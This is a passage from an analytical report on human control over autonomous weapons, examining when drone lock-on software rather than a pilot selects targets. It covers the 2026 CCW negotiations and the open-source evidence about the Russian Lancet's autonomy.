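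The tracking criterion is also partly lost. The question about prediction captures some of it, but a weapon can be predictable without being responsive to reasons. An anti-personnel mine is one of the most predictable weapons, yet it responds to no moral reason, because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A simple patch tracker is a little like this, because a pilot may know that it won't respond to a white flag.

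The SIPRI–ICRC report gave the environment its own heading, but the five questions here split it between the limits on an attack and the user's ability to predict it. That makes it easier to forget that the presence of civilians can matter more than anything about the drone. The questions also concentrate on a single attack. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* describes control as something people build in before, during and after a weapon's use, and much of what happens before and after can only be seen across many attacks. An army that studies and corrects its failures has more control over its drones than one that doesn't, even if their pilots would answer all five questions identically.

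The questions are also unweighted. Article 36 treats its elements as cumulative, with a test of sufficiency for each, but neither it nor anyone else has specified what counts as sufficient. Two careful people could therefore agree on every answer about a drone and still disagree about whether a human meaningfully controlled it.

### What binds an army today

No treaty obliges Russia or Ukraine to meet these criteria as such, but the general law of war binds both countries, above all the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which both have joined. Under the Protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take care in choosing their weapons, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The advocacy group Article 36 reads these duties as already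 requiring human judgement over each attack. On that reading, the criteria spell out an existing obligation, and a lawyer could use them to argue that a particular strike was unlawful.

The opposing view is that the law already applies and needs no additions. Russia took this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

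The weakness of that view, which Article 36 identified ten years earlier, is that the law requires someone to judge an attack without saying how much that person must know. Still, Turkey has a point about constant control. A rule requiring it would outlaw many guided missiles as well as the locked drones, and none of the main frameworks goes that far.

States came closest to a common list in the expert group. The December 2025 draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed, and it names measures by which states should ensure it. They should:

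- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with humans assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters;
- ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
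- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

This resembles the five questions quite closely, but the wording is weaker than it looks. The draft uses "should", and its "and/or" could allow a self-destruct mechanism in place of a human who can call off the attack. The measures also apply only to weapons that meet the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon, so a government that denies its drones meet that definition can ignore them.

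The text was also provisional, and delegations changed it before the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair told the preparatory meeting that the final version still requires human judgement and control and specifies how people exercise it. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report didn't fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

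Those negotiations did not follow. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument on these weapons. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent a treaty mandate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

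In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed during the final night. At around two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold harshly criticizes the outcome and concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

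Switzerland's description is fair about the procedure, since the experts now have an instrument to draft and a deadline. The decision changes nothing in the near term for the drones in Ukraine. The experts can recommend a binding protocol in 2028, but the member states would have to adopt it by consensus, and it would apply only to the forces of countries that accepted it. Russia can block its adoption or decline to join. Campaigners got around a similar deadlock over landmines and cluster munitions by negotiating treaties outside the CCW, but Russia has joined neither treaty.

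## Does a locked drone select its own target?

Whether the UN group's draft measures apply to a drone with a lock module depends largely on whether the drone selects its own target. Makers and governments can argue that it doesn't, because a person marks the target before the software takes over. This argument is strong when the software follows the marked object continuously. It is much weaker when the software loses the object and has to find it again, or when the person merely accepts a target that the software proposed.

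### What counts as selecting

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon rely on two verbs, "select" and "engage". Hardly anyone disputes that engaging a target means attacking it, but selecting is harder to define. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, finds no authoritative account of what selecting involves. Sari starts from the ordinary meaning, which is to choose between alternatives by some criteria.

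The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 distinguishes autonomous weapons, which need no further intervention by an operator once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which are "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel and former US deputy defense secretary, explains that the Pentagon classes homing missiles as semi-autonomous because a human chooses what they attack. He also offers a quick test, which is whether a human chooses the target before activating the weapon or the weapon selects it afterward.

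A locked drone passes this test if "activating" means switching on the lock, because the pilot has already found the truck by then. If "activating" means launching the drone, the pilot chooses the target after activation, but that choice is a further intervention by the operator. Either way, the directive seems to treat the drone as semi-autonomous.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also uses "select and engage". Sari reports that from 2015 to 2018 the ICRC read "select" broadly enough to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. On that reading, every lock module partly selects its target, because it tracks it. In 2025 the ICRC proposed naming identification as a separate function. By this definition, a weapon identifies a target by scanning its surroundings and matching what it finds against a target profile, which a simple patch tracker doesn't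 do.

The UN group's June 2026 text describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by its human operator. Setting a category of targets in advance does not exclude a weapon from this definition. A weapon is excluded when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". Delegations were still changing this paragraph in September. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of it. Under that understanding, the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. A specific group must be one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, not a class of objects from which the weapon picks.

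The American category of semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use, whereas the UN definition depends on capability. This could matter for a module such as ZIR, whose software, according to CSIS, can detect targets and lock on by itself. If the pilot always marks targets by hand, the drone is arguably semi-autonomous in US terms, as long as its army intends to use it only that way. Under the UN text, the drone has the capability of an autonomous weapon and stays outside the definition only because a person determines the target in each attack.

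The answer can also depend on whether a definition uses "and" or "or". One bill in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by themselves. Taken alone, that "or" would make every locked drone an autonomous weapon, because the drone attacks by itself once the link fails. It would also make a heat-seeking missile one. Another bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), uses "select and engage". Sari describes the same dispute in Geneva, where some delegations wanted "and/or" to close loopholes, while others wanted "and" so that the definition would not cover weapons that armies already use lawfully.

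### The case for the pilot

The argument that a lock module doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon has two premises:

1. An autonomous weapon selects its own target.
2. With a lock module, a person marks one object before the software takes over.

Lorenz Meier of Auterion reasons this way when he says his company isn't picking targets autonomously. Governments make similar arguments. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Israel's delegate said in the 1 September debate that what matters is who determines the target, and that once personnel have done so, a human has already made "the critical targeting judgment".

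Anyone who prefers the wording with "or" will reject the first premise. They can argue that the danger lies in the seconds when nobody can intervene, which may be a locked drone's whole final approach. That is a good reason to ask whether anyone can stop the drone, but it doesn't show that the drone chose its target. A definition that merges the two questions would also cover torpedoes and missiles that armed forces have used since the 1940s, and many states would reject it.

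A more technical objection is that the tracker selects constantly, because picking the best match in every video frame involves alternatives, criteria and a choice. But as long as the tracker works, the alternatives are only possible positions of the same truck. Sari similarly argues that a homing weapon refines the point of impact, rather than choosing between targets, when it uses its sensors to hit a preselected target more accurately.

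The second premise is accurate for most lock modules, judging by what makers, soldiers and reporters on both sides describe, but it covers only the moment of marking. The conclusion follows only if the drone then attacks the object the person marked, a third premise that the argument's defenders rarely state.

The law gives a reason to insist on this. Sari divides the duty to verify a target under the first Additional Protocol into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed these checks. Sari calls the last part *individuation* and argues that the duty continues until the attack begins. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's paper, gives the example of an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets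 but not whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

An FPV pilot can do all four parts at the moment of lock. After the drone loses its link, only the tracker connects the pilot's decision to the object the drone hits.

### Followed, lost, or merely accepted

Suppose a pilot marks a lone tank in a field, the link fails, and the software tracks the tank without interruption for eight seconds until the drone hits it. Under any definition that requires the weapon to choose between targets, the human selected this one. Norway's delegate told the United Nations meeting that an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate would be specific enough to take a weapon out of the definition. Richard Moyes of Article 36, as quoted by Sari, has a stricter standard, which asks for human legal judgement about an attack "on that specific military objective at that time".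 A pilot who has just looked at the tank seems to meet that standard too.

Some delegations wanted to narrow the exclusion. Norway supported a point from Brazil that the personnel should also have determined the circumstances of the engagement. Singapore objected that nobody can fully determine those, because the weather changes and the enemy reacts, and suggested that personnel take the anticipated circumstances into account instead. Norway's wording could matter a great deal for a weapon that arrives an hour after someone chose its target, but it makes little difference for a drone that strikes within seconds.

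Suppose the pilot marks a truck, the link fails, and the truck drives behind a line of trees. Two trucks of the same type come out, and the software sends the drone after the one that better matches its stored image. The software has then chosen between two possible targets without human involvement, even if it picked the truck the pilot marked. If it picked the other truck, the drone attacks an object that no person selected.

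One can reply that the software is only looking for the truck the pilot marked. A police officer who searches a crowd for a named suspect hasn't chosen whom to arrest. This is a fair point, but its strength depends on what the software can recognise. If it can identify the marked truck by a dent or a torn tarpaulin, it is like an officer with a photograph of the suspect. Software that can only recognise a green truck of about the right size is matching objects against a profile, as Harpy does with radar signals over a far larger area.

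The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, an American weapon of the 1980s, shows how a search for one target can turn into a search for a class of targets. A ship's crew fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the missile found nothing there, it searched the whole area the enemy ship could have reached at top speed since launch. Work classes the missile as an autonomous weapon, even though the crew had one ship in mind.

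The same reasoning works for the truck. If it has been out of sight for $t$ seconds and can move at speed $v$, it may be anywhere in a circle of area

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

A truck moving at 10 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,300 square metres after two seconds out of sight, and of more than 31,000 after ten. If similar vehicles are scattered at random, ten to the square kilometre, the chance that at least one other is inside the circle rises from about 1% to 27%. A convoy would make it much higher. Losing sight of the truck for a moment behind a telegraph pole therefore hardly matters, but losing it for ten seconds behind a wood may. This also fits the reason Sari gives for leaving preselected targets out of the definition. That reason assumes a unique target "at a known location", and the truck's location is no longer known once it is behind the trees.

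Lawyers disagree about whether software may take over at this point. Sari notes that Norway's military manual requires soldiers who lose sight of a person they plan to attack to identify that person again. Without a link, only the software can do this for a drone's target. The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate legal determinations to machines but accepts that machines may carry out some technical tasks, and checking whether a truck is the same one looks technical. Sari thinks the technical and the legal can't be separated this way, because confirming the object is part of the legal duty, but still concludes that a machine may do it. The Lieber Institute version adds the condition that the operator must be able to anticipate how the system will perform the task and account for it afterwards, but few pilots could say how their module would choose between two similar trucks.

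The answer also depends on whether the pilot selected one truck or the whole convoy. If the pilot chose the convoy, a human had determined both trucks as targets. Norway's delegate counted "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" as a specific group, but not enemy soldiers scattered across the battlefield. The Pentagon is similarly permissive about the CBU-105, a bomb that Work describes as releasing 40 small warheads over an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres. Each warhead can pick out an armoured vehicle for itself, but the Pentagon counts the bomb as semi-autonomous because a human chose the group. An army could abuse this rule by claiming after a wrong hit that the pilot had meant the entire convoy, so the pilot should have to choose the group before the lock.

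Software that proposes targets raises the opposite problem, because the machine acts before the human does. The software draws boxes around several vehicles, the pilot accepts one, and the drone attacks it. Formally, a person selected the target. Sari reports a worry in the UN group that, if selection is defined narrowly, a weapon could fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon just because an operator rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. The United States has conceded part of this. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes its delegation as saying that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation, so it was not arguing against such software in general.

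When software draws boxes around possible targets, a pilot who can see a turret and a gun barrel inside a box still chooses what to attack, but one who sees three grey pixels and trusts the label loses most of that choice. One way to test for this is to insert wrong boxes in a simulator and count how often pilots reject them. Suppose 80% of the software's boxes are right and pilots accept 95% of those. If they also accept 90% of the wrong ones, 81% of approved targets are right, so the human check barely improves on the software alone. If they accept only 10% of the wrong ones, 97% of approved targets are right.

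These cases suggest that selection passes to the machine when more than one object could be the target and the software chooses which one the drone attacks, with no person able to check the choice. This never happens during an unbroken lock. If the truck passes behind trees, it happens when the software looks for the truck again and a similar vehicle could be nearby. If the software proposes targets by drawing boxes, it happens before the lock when the pilot accepts a box they have no means of judging. If a crew sends out a drone to find any truck on a road and nobody marks one, the machine selects the target from the start.

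### Missiles that home after launch

Defenders of lock modules can point to eight decades of weapons that steer themselves to a target. In May 1943 the United States first used the Fido torpedo in combat. Aircraft dropped it into the Atlantic, and it homed in on the sound of German submarines. Heat-seeking air-to-air missiles followed in 1958. In Work's view, such weapons are effective, reliable and safe when a human starts the attack. Delegations in Geneva widely regard homing missiles as outside the definition, according to Sari, and some objected in 2026 to wording that might include them.

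A human selects the target of an FPV drone at least as directly as the target of some of these missiles. When a missile locks on after launch, the operator fires it expecting it to find the intended target, as the United States explained in a paper that Sari cites. The drone pilot, by contrast, has the object on screen when the lock begins. If the missile is not an autonomous weapon, it is hard to see why a drone with an unbroken lock should be.

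But a drone module that finds lost targets is more likely to encounter a lookalike. Little under the wartime Atlantic sounded like a submarine, whereas a truck on a village road may have other trucks around it, some of them civilian.

A heat-seeking missile that turns towards a decoy flare hits something nobody selected, but no one concludes that it is an autonomous weapon. The same should apply to a tracker that slips off its target by accident. Finding a lost target again is different because developers build this function on purpose, so that the software can select which object to pursue when it is unclear which one is the target.

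A closer comparison is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with target recognition. Normally, the aircrew assigns a target to each bomb. According to the manufacturer, Rafael, the user's rules should determine whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack another. Sari uses this to show that an operator can move the boundary between human and machine selection without changing the weapon's design. The developer of a lock module makes a related decision when setting how close a match must be before the drone resumes its attack. With a looser setting, fewer drones lose their targets and crash, but more hit the wrong vehicle. The Lieber Institute article suggests that designers could make a weapon break off whenever an attack would raise legal questions it can't handle. A module that ended the attack after a long gap in tracking would apply the same idea to lost targets.

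The United States has used homing weapons, but it has not approved every weapon that finds targets by itself. It developed a small loitering weapon called LOCAAS, which could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers, or a larger area if it flew a shorter distance. The weapon was tested successfully but never fielded. Work says that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights.

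### Whether price, numbers and testing matter

A lock module can cost less than $100, and Ukrainian firms may put a new version into use within weeks. This probably explains some people's unease about these drones better than any theory of target selection does. But in a submission to the UN, the United States argued that a definition of autonomous weapons should depend on the function a machine performs, not on how sophisticated its reasoning is, partly because technical criteria go out of date. This seems right on the question of who selects the target. If the tracker follows the marked tank all the way, the pilot chose the target, regardless of what the tracker cost.

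Using locked drones in large numbers doesn't change who selects the target, but it increases the harm a given error rate causes. Suppose one attack in 200 ends with the weapon following the wrong vehicle. An army that fires 100 missiles a year would average one such mistake every two years, while an army that carries out 10,000 locked attacks a month would average 50 a month. The true rate could be far lower or higher. Still, it is reasonable to demand a lower error rate from a weapon used 10,000 times a month, whether or not anyone calls it autonomous.

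Test results are a better reason to change the verdict, at least for targets that the software loses and finds again. If a module returns to the right truck 99 times in 100 with a similar truck beside it, it is fair to say that the pilot's choice still determines what the drone attacks. If it does so only 55 times in 100, it is little better than chance. The Ukrainian ministry's description of its September 2026 trial doesn't mention a second vehicle, so the trial offers no evidence on this point. Without such a test, it is uncertain whether the pilot or the software selects the target after a long gap in tracking.

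The UN text makes this harder to fix. The June version, as the Lieber Institute article describes it, requires the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That requirement applies only to weapons that meet the text's definition. A government can therefore cite the pilot's mark to keep a module outside the definition, and the module is then exempt from the requirement that would have shown whether the mark still counts after the truck goes behind the trees. The general law of war still applies, but this gap supports the concern some delegations raised about loopholes.

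Including such drones in the definition would not ban them. American policy, for example, does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have said it does (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Work describes Directive 3000.09 as setting broad policies and an internal process through which senior leaders approve or reject new uses of autonomy. A module that chooses between similar-looking objects would therefore face more scrutiny before use, but an army could apply the same scrutiny without deciding whether the drone meets the definition.

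## What a weapon can do and how it is used: the Lancet

Whether a definition turns on what a weapon is capable of or on how its army intends to use it, an outsider who wants to apply it needs facts that armies rarely publish. Analysts have tried for years to establish such facts about the Russian Lancet, and they often seem to disagree when they are really talking about different things:

- A *claimed capability* is something the maker says the weapon can do. A brochure is enough to establish that the claim exists.
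- An *available mode* is a way of operating that the weapon really has, whether or not any crew switches it on. To establish that, you need the software, a test, or footage that is hard to explain without this mode.
- The *mode in use* is how the crew operated the weapon in one particular strike. The best evidence is a flight log or a credible account from the crew.

A claim that a drone can search for targets by itself doesn't prove that it can, or that crews use that mode if it exists. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that the drone has the mode, and 20% likely that a crew would use it if it existed, should think it only 10% likely that a given strike was an unaided search. Inferring capability from use is just as risky. Even if operators were at the controls in a hundred strikes, the drone may still have a search mode that none of them used.

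### A claim the maker never made

In March 2022, photographs from Kyiv showed a crashed KUB-BLA, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, the Russian firm that also makes the Lancet. WIRED reported the maker's claim that the drone could identify targets with AI, but cautioned that it was unclear whether the drone had done so in Ukraine. Other outlets repeated the story without the caution. Fortune (2022), for example, reported that some of these drones had AI software that let them hunt for particular kinds of targets.

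In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, published that May, Gregory Allen traced the claim to two of the company's own documents. One was a Russian-language press release about ZALA's "Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification", software that recognises objects by class. It described products for industry and farming and mentioned neither the KUB nor any military use. According to the other, the KUB's 2019 launch announcement, the operator enters the target's coordinates by hand or the drone gets them from a "payload targeting image". That phrase is vague, but it fits many guided weapons that have no advanced AI. An executive at Rostec, the state conglomerate behind the manufacturer, had also compared the KUB to the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operators pick targets from a video feed.

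So journalists had combined a civilian product with a weapon and attributed the result to the maker. The Canadian Network for Strategic Analysis likewise found no sign in Russian sources that the KUB selects targets. It found only that the KUB flies by itself to a target a human has already chosen.

Allen also argues that Kalashnikov, ZALA's parent company, would hardly have left such a feature out of its advertising, since it was promoting the KUB heavily and had talked openly about wanting AI weapons. This is a good argument because arms makers want to mention anything that might attract buyers, but the same incentive makes their positive claims weak evidence. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, complains in Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* (2024) that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims" about its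 weapons, especially autonomous ones.

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, agree that the KUB fact sheet doesn't mention image matching, but they also cite analysts who think operators can load pictures of a target, such as an Abrams tank, and let the drone search for a match. If they are right, it is unclear whether anyone checks the match before the drone attacks.

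### What ZALA says about the Lancet

The Lancet's maker, ZALA, claims that the weapon is autonomous. According to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), the Lancet-3 weighs 12 kg, has a range of 40 km and can fly for 40 minutes. The modernised Lancet-3M reportedly flies for an hour and carries a 5 kg warhead instead of a 3 kg one. ZALA unveiled the Lancet in 2019, Russian special forces tested it in Syria, and Russian forces began using it in large numbers in Ukraine in October 2022.

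ZALA advertises the Lancet-3 as "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". The word "given" could mean that a person has already chosen the target. CSIS quotes a version in which the drone finds and hits "a target", which sounds more like an unaided search. Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, went further in November 2022, saying the Lancet could carry out reconnaissance and attack targets autonomously.

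Watts and Bode list three ways of guiding the Lancet. It can fly to GPS coordinates, an operator can pilot it by hand, or the crew can use what Russian sources call "combined technology". In their report, Bode and Watts cite David Hambling, a freelance journalist who writes for Forbes, on this last mode, in which the drone reportedly flies to a holding area and then uses its camera to find a target without human guidance. The Lancet also sends back live video, so an operator can inspect the target before the strike. Bode and Watts call this a "human-in-the-loop" functionality. Both descriptions can be accurate because one weapon can have several modes, but neither shows how crews usually fly it.

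The Kyiv Independent describes how longer-range reconnaissance drones such as the Orlan-10 find a target before the crew launches a Lancet at it. A person has therefore normally looked at a particular howitzer or radar before the launch. Even at its stated top speed of about 300 km/h, a Lancet needs eight minutes to fly 40 km, and the howitzer may have moved by then. Either the operator or the software then has to find it again.

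In 2022, Allen concluded that Russia probably had not yet used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Russian forces had flown the Lancet by remote control in Syria, but nobody had confirmed that it was in Ukraine. Allen expected that once it arrived, Russia would be tempted to turn on its autonomous functions, if they worked as advertised, because jamming would make remote control harder.

### Twenty-four weapons on paper

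The catalogue by Watts and Bode, which covers 24 loitering munitions from ten countries, remains one of the most careful public attempts to sort out such claims. Watts and Bode wanted to cover established Israeli and American makers, newer producers such as Turkey and China, and weapons used in combat, but they also included some that never entered service. Each entry treats flying, attacking and human control over targeting separately. This is useful because an operator may still choose the target for a drone that finds its own way to an area.

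Wherever possible, the authors started with material from manufacturers and defence ministries, then added news reports, other catalogues and social media posts. A native Russian speaker helped with the two Russian weapons. The authors found that all 24 weapons appeared to have some automatic navigation and that most makers advertised a human in the loop. At least eight weapons were said to have software that recognises targets or objects.

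All this describes what the weapons are claimed to do much better than how they are used. Bode and Watts neither observed tests nor used the weapons, and they warn that makers may exaggerate autonomy in their marketing and play it down at the United Nations. They also didn't know the rules under which crews operate, so they "cannot claim to know whether these capabilities are used in practice". Still, they conclude that the weapons they examined appear to have a latent capability to select and strike targets without further human intervention. The qualification "appear" matters because most of the evidence comes from sellers.

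The lists also don't quite match. The KUB is among the eight weapons with recognition software, although the authors found it unclear whether it has any. The Lancet is missing from that list, although it is one of only two weapons for which they found references to AI. Recognition software doesn't have to use AI, so this isn't strictly a contradiction, but it shows how much such a count depends on the wording of brochures.

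The entry also describes an older configuration of the Lancet-3. Its sources were last checked in January 2023, and Russia added machine vision to the weapon in the second half of that year. The entry's statement that the targeting software seemed designed mainly for stationary objects may have been correct when written but out of date within months.

Watts reached a stricter conclusion than the catalogue's in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, his April 2023 evidence to the House of Lords. He wrote that open sources generally can't settle whether a system is an autonomous weapon, because outsiders can't verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

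### What strike videos showed

From the autumn of 2023, Russian videos of Lancet strikes often showed the operator's screen, with a box that followed the target and a message that the target was locked. As Breaking Defense points out, you can't tell from video alone whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for the operator. The box also doesn't show who chose the object inside it. The EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* therefore goes too far when it takes a green box and the words "target acquired" to suggest that the Lancet could now detect and recognise targets independently.

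The most informative clip, which the Institute for the Study of War describes, is from late January 2024 and shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last minute and striking a pile of debris. A successful hit looks much the same on video whether a person or the software was steering, but an operator with a clear view of the vehicle would have had little reason to dive into rubble. A control fault might explain the turn, but SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) describes the lock moving to the debris too, which such a fault wouldn't explain. The clip is therefore fairly good evidence that target lock was an available mode and that this crew used it. Nobody corrected the error, perhaps because the link had failed or there was too little time.

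Hambling noticed in mid-February 2024 that the box and the message were missing from about two weeks of Lancet videos. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and then withdrawn it. Pettyjohn and two other experts told Breaking Defense that this was plausible or even probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, said he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted any could exist.

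Chance is an unlikely explanation for the missing boxes. If half of all strikes had still used the lock, the probability of seeing no box in ten videos would be only about one in a thousand. Ten is just an example, as Breaking Defense doesn't give the number of videos. Something had probably changed, but it could have been the display or the way the Russians edited their clips rather than the guidance.

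Two weeks later, on 1 March, SOFX reported that Lancet screens now showed the names of vehicles, such as the 2S1 Gvozdika self-propelled gun or the Leopard 2 tank, instead of a general lock message. ZALA may have withdrawn a faulty version and replaced it with a better one, or it may have been preparing an update all along. Someone grading the Lancet from videos would have reached three different results using footage from the previous autumn, mid-February and March.

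These accounts are less independent than they look. SOFX lists Forbes among its sources, Breaking Defense built its article around Hambling's analysis, and the Institute for the Study of War cites the same analysis in its June 2025 paper. Several of the assessments thus rest at least partly on one journalist's review of many videos. He may well have been right, but articles that repeat his observation don't corroborate it.

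### A name on a screen

The vehicle names suggest that the software identified targets automatically. SOFX cautiously interprets the change this way, and that seems the most natural reading. If the software labelled a howitzer "2S1 Gvozdika" during the flight, it did more than follow a patch of the image. But a crew that already knew the target from a scout drone could have selected the name from a menu, or an editor could have added it before publication.

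Even a genuine label does not show whether the operator or the software chose the target. The software may label only the object that the operator has marked, label every vehicle in view and leave the operator to choose one, or choose one itself. The screen could look the same in all three cases by the time the drone dives. A video of the whole search, from the first view of the area to the lock, would be far more useful than one of the last ten seconds.

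It is also unclear whether the software runs on the drone, where it can keep working after the link fails, or on the operator's computer, where it needs the video link and is useless once jamming cuts that link. This is hard to tell from the published recordings, because a recording made on the operator's screen shows only what arrived while the link was working. Such recordings therefore show the least about strikes in which the link was lost early, which matter most for human control.

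A wrong name would again suggest that the software had produced it, since a crew that knew it was attacking a howitzer is unlikely to type in "Leopard 2". A large set of unedited videos would also make it possible to calculate an error rate. But the Russian side chooses what to publish and has little interest in showing failures.

Videos mislead about the outcome of a strike as well as the mode of guidance, even though the outcome should be much easier to see. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a RUSI report on Lancet hits that failed to damage artillery. One Ukrainian officer had watched his gun being "destroyed" online several times, though it still worked.

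### The computer on board and later assessments

Wreckage can show whether a drone has enough computing power for target recognition. A summary of Hambling's February article on the website Best of AI identifies the Lancet's computer as an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small module designed to run AI in devices such as drones. Allen had expected Western sanctions to leave Russia short of chips for advanced AI, but the TX2 was apparently still available through the Chinese marketplace Alibaba. The summary also raises doubts about how well the module can identify objects on the ground without human oversight.

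Such a module could run onboard target recognition, but it could just as well run a simple tracker. In May 2025 United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-run outlet, reported on a newer Russian drone with a Jetson module, a 14-megapixel camera and a laser rangefinder. According to the article, this drone can find targets by itself, while the Lancet "relies heavily on operator input". If both drones contain Jetson modules, the difference must come mainly from their software, their sensors or the way crews use them. Software or a flight log from a captured Lancet would be much better evidence than the name of its chip.

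Later assessments are mostly sceptical. CNAS called the Lancet-3's autonomy claims "unverified" in early February 2024. Its report *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) found that it was often difficult to estimate whether Russia's defence ministry had actually used AI-enabled weapons. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War said that drones with machine vision can't tell targets apart by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with software that distinguishes a Gvozdika from a Leopard 2, unless the crew supplied the names or the names were too often wrong to be useful.

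T2COM (2025), a US Army paper from December, describes Russia's use of AI-enabled weapons as "varied, but insufficient" and says that on the battlefield Russia had mainly used AI to process data. That judgement covers an entire army and doesn't establish what a current Lancet can do. There seems to be no detailed public assessment of the Lancet's software from 2026, so any grade for the newest versions is partly a guess based on older ones.

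### Grading the Lancet

The table applies the five questions about human control to each mode separately, because a single grade would hide the differences between modes. The last column describes a mode that Russian sources claim but nobody outside Russia has confirmed.

| | Operator steers to impact | Software follows a marked target | Software finds a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | A person | A person, unless the lock slips | The software, if the mode exists |
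| What limits bind the attack? | Range and endurance; others **unknown** | Range and endurance; others **unknown** | Range and endurance; others **unknown** |
| Can anyone stop it? | Yes, while the link works | With a link: **unknown**. Without one: no | **Unknown** |
| Can the user predict it? | Mostly; behaviour after link loss **unknown** | Not reliably in January 2024; **unknown** since | **Unknown** |
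| Can it be traced to a responsible person? | Maker known; person **unknown** | Maker known; person **unknown** | Maker known; person **unknown** |

An ordinary Lancet strike probably does well on the criterion that a human choose the target. If a scout drone has found a howitzer and the Lancet's operator has then seen it on the screen, two crews have had a chance to look at it. Ukrainian decoys regularly fool Russian drone operators, but an operator who attacks a wooden howitzer has still chosen the target, though wrongly, rather than left the choice to software.

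The operator's ability to stop an attack is less certain than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Most weapons in the catalogue have a function for breaking off an attack, according to the makers or other sources, but the entry for the Lancet mentions none. An operator who steers by hand can steer away, but nobody seems to have shown publicly that an operator can cancel a lock in the last seconds. The range and endurance limits are little guide to the limits a crew sets for a particular attack, such as the types of target or the area in which the drone may search.

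The debris incident shows one way the lock could fail, which counts against its predictability, but a single clip can't show how often this happened. Russian crews had more control than the video suggests if they knew about the fault and avoided using the lock near civilians, and less if ZALA had told them the lock was reliable.

"Unknown" in the table means unknown to the public. The Russian military presumably knows who authorises a Lancet strike and may keep records of it. An outside assessor therefore cannot grade the Lancet on these points. Counting every unknown as a failure of control would be wrong, and so would passing the Lancet because its maker mentions an operator.

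Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Watts points out that the United States once explained to the UN expert group how it had automated a system that defends its bases against rockets and mortar shells, and what the system's operators do. Russia could give a similar presentation on the Lancet, without publishing any code, that covers who approves a strike, whether the operator can cancel a lock, and what the drone does when the link fails.

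## Limits on an attack and the power to stop it

It is unclear whether a Lancet operator can cancel a lock. On an FPV drone with a lock module, nobody can cancel it once the link fails. But the drone has only a short distance left to fly, so it does much better on limits of area and time. Whether the short flight makes up for the lost power to stop the attack depends largely on what the target is and who is nearby.

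### How much can change before impact

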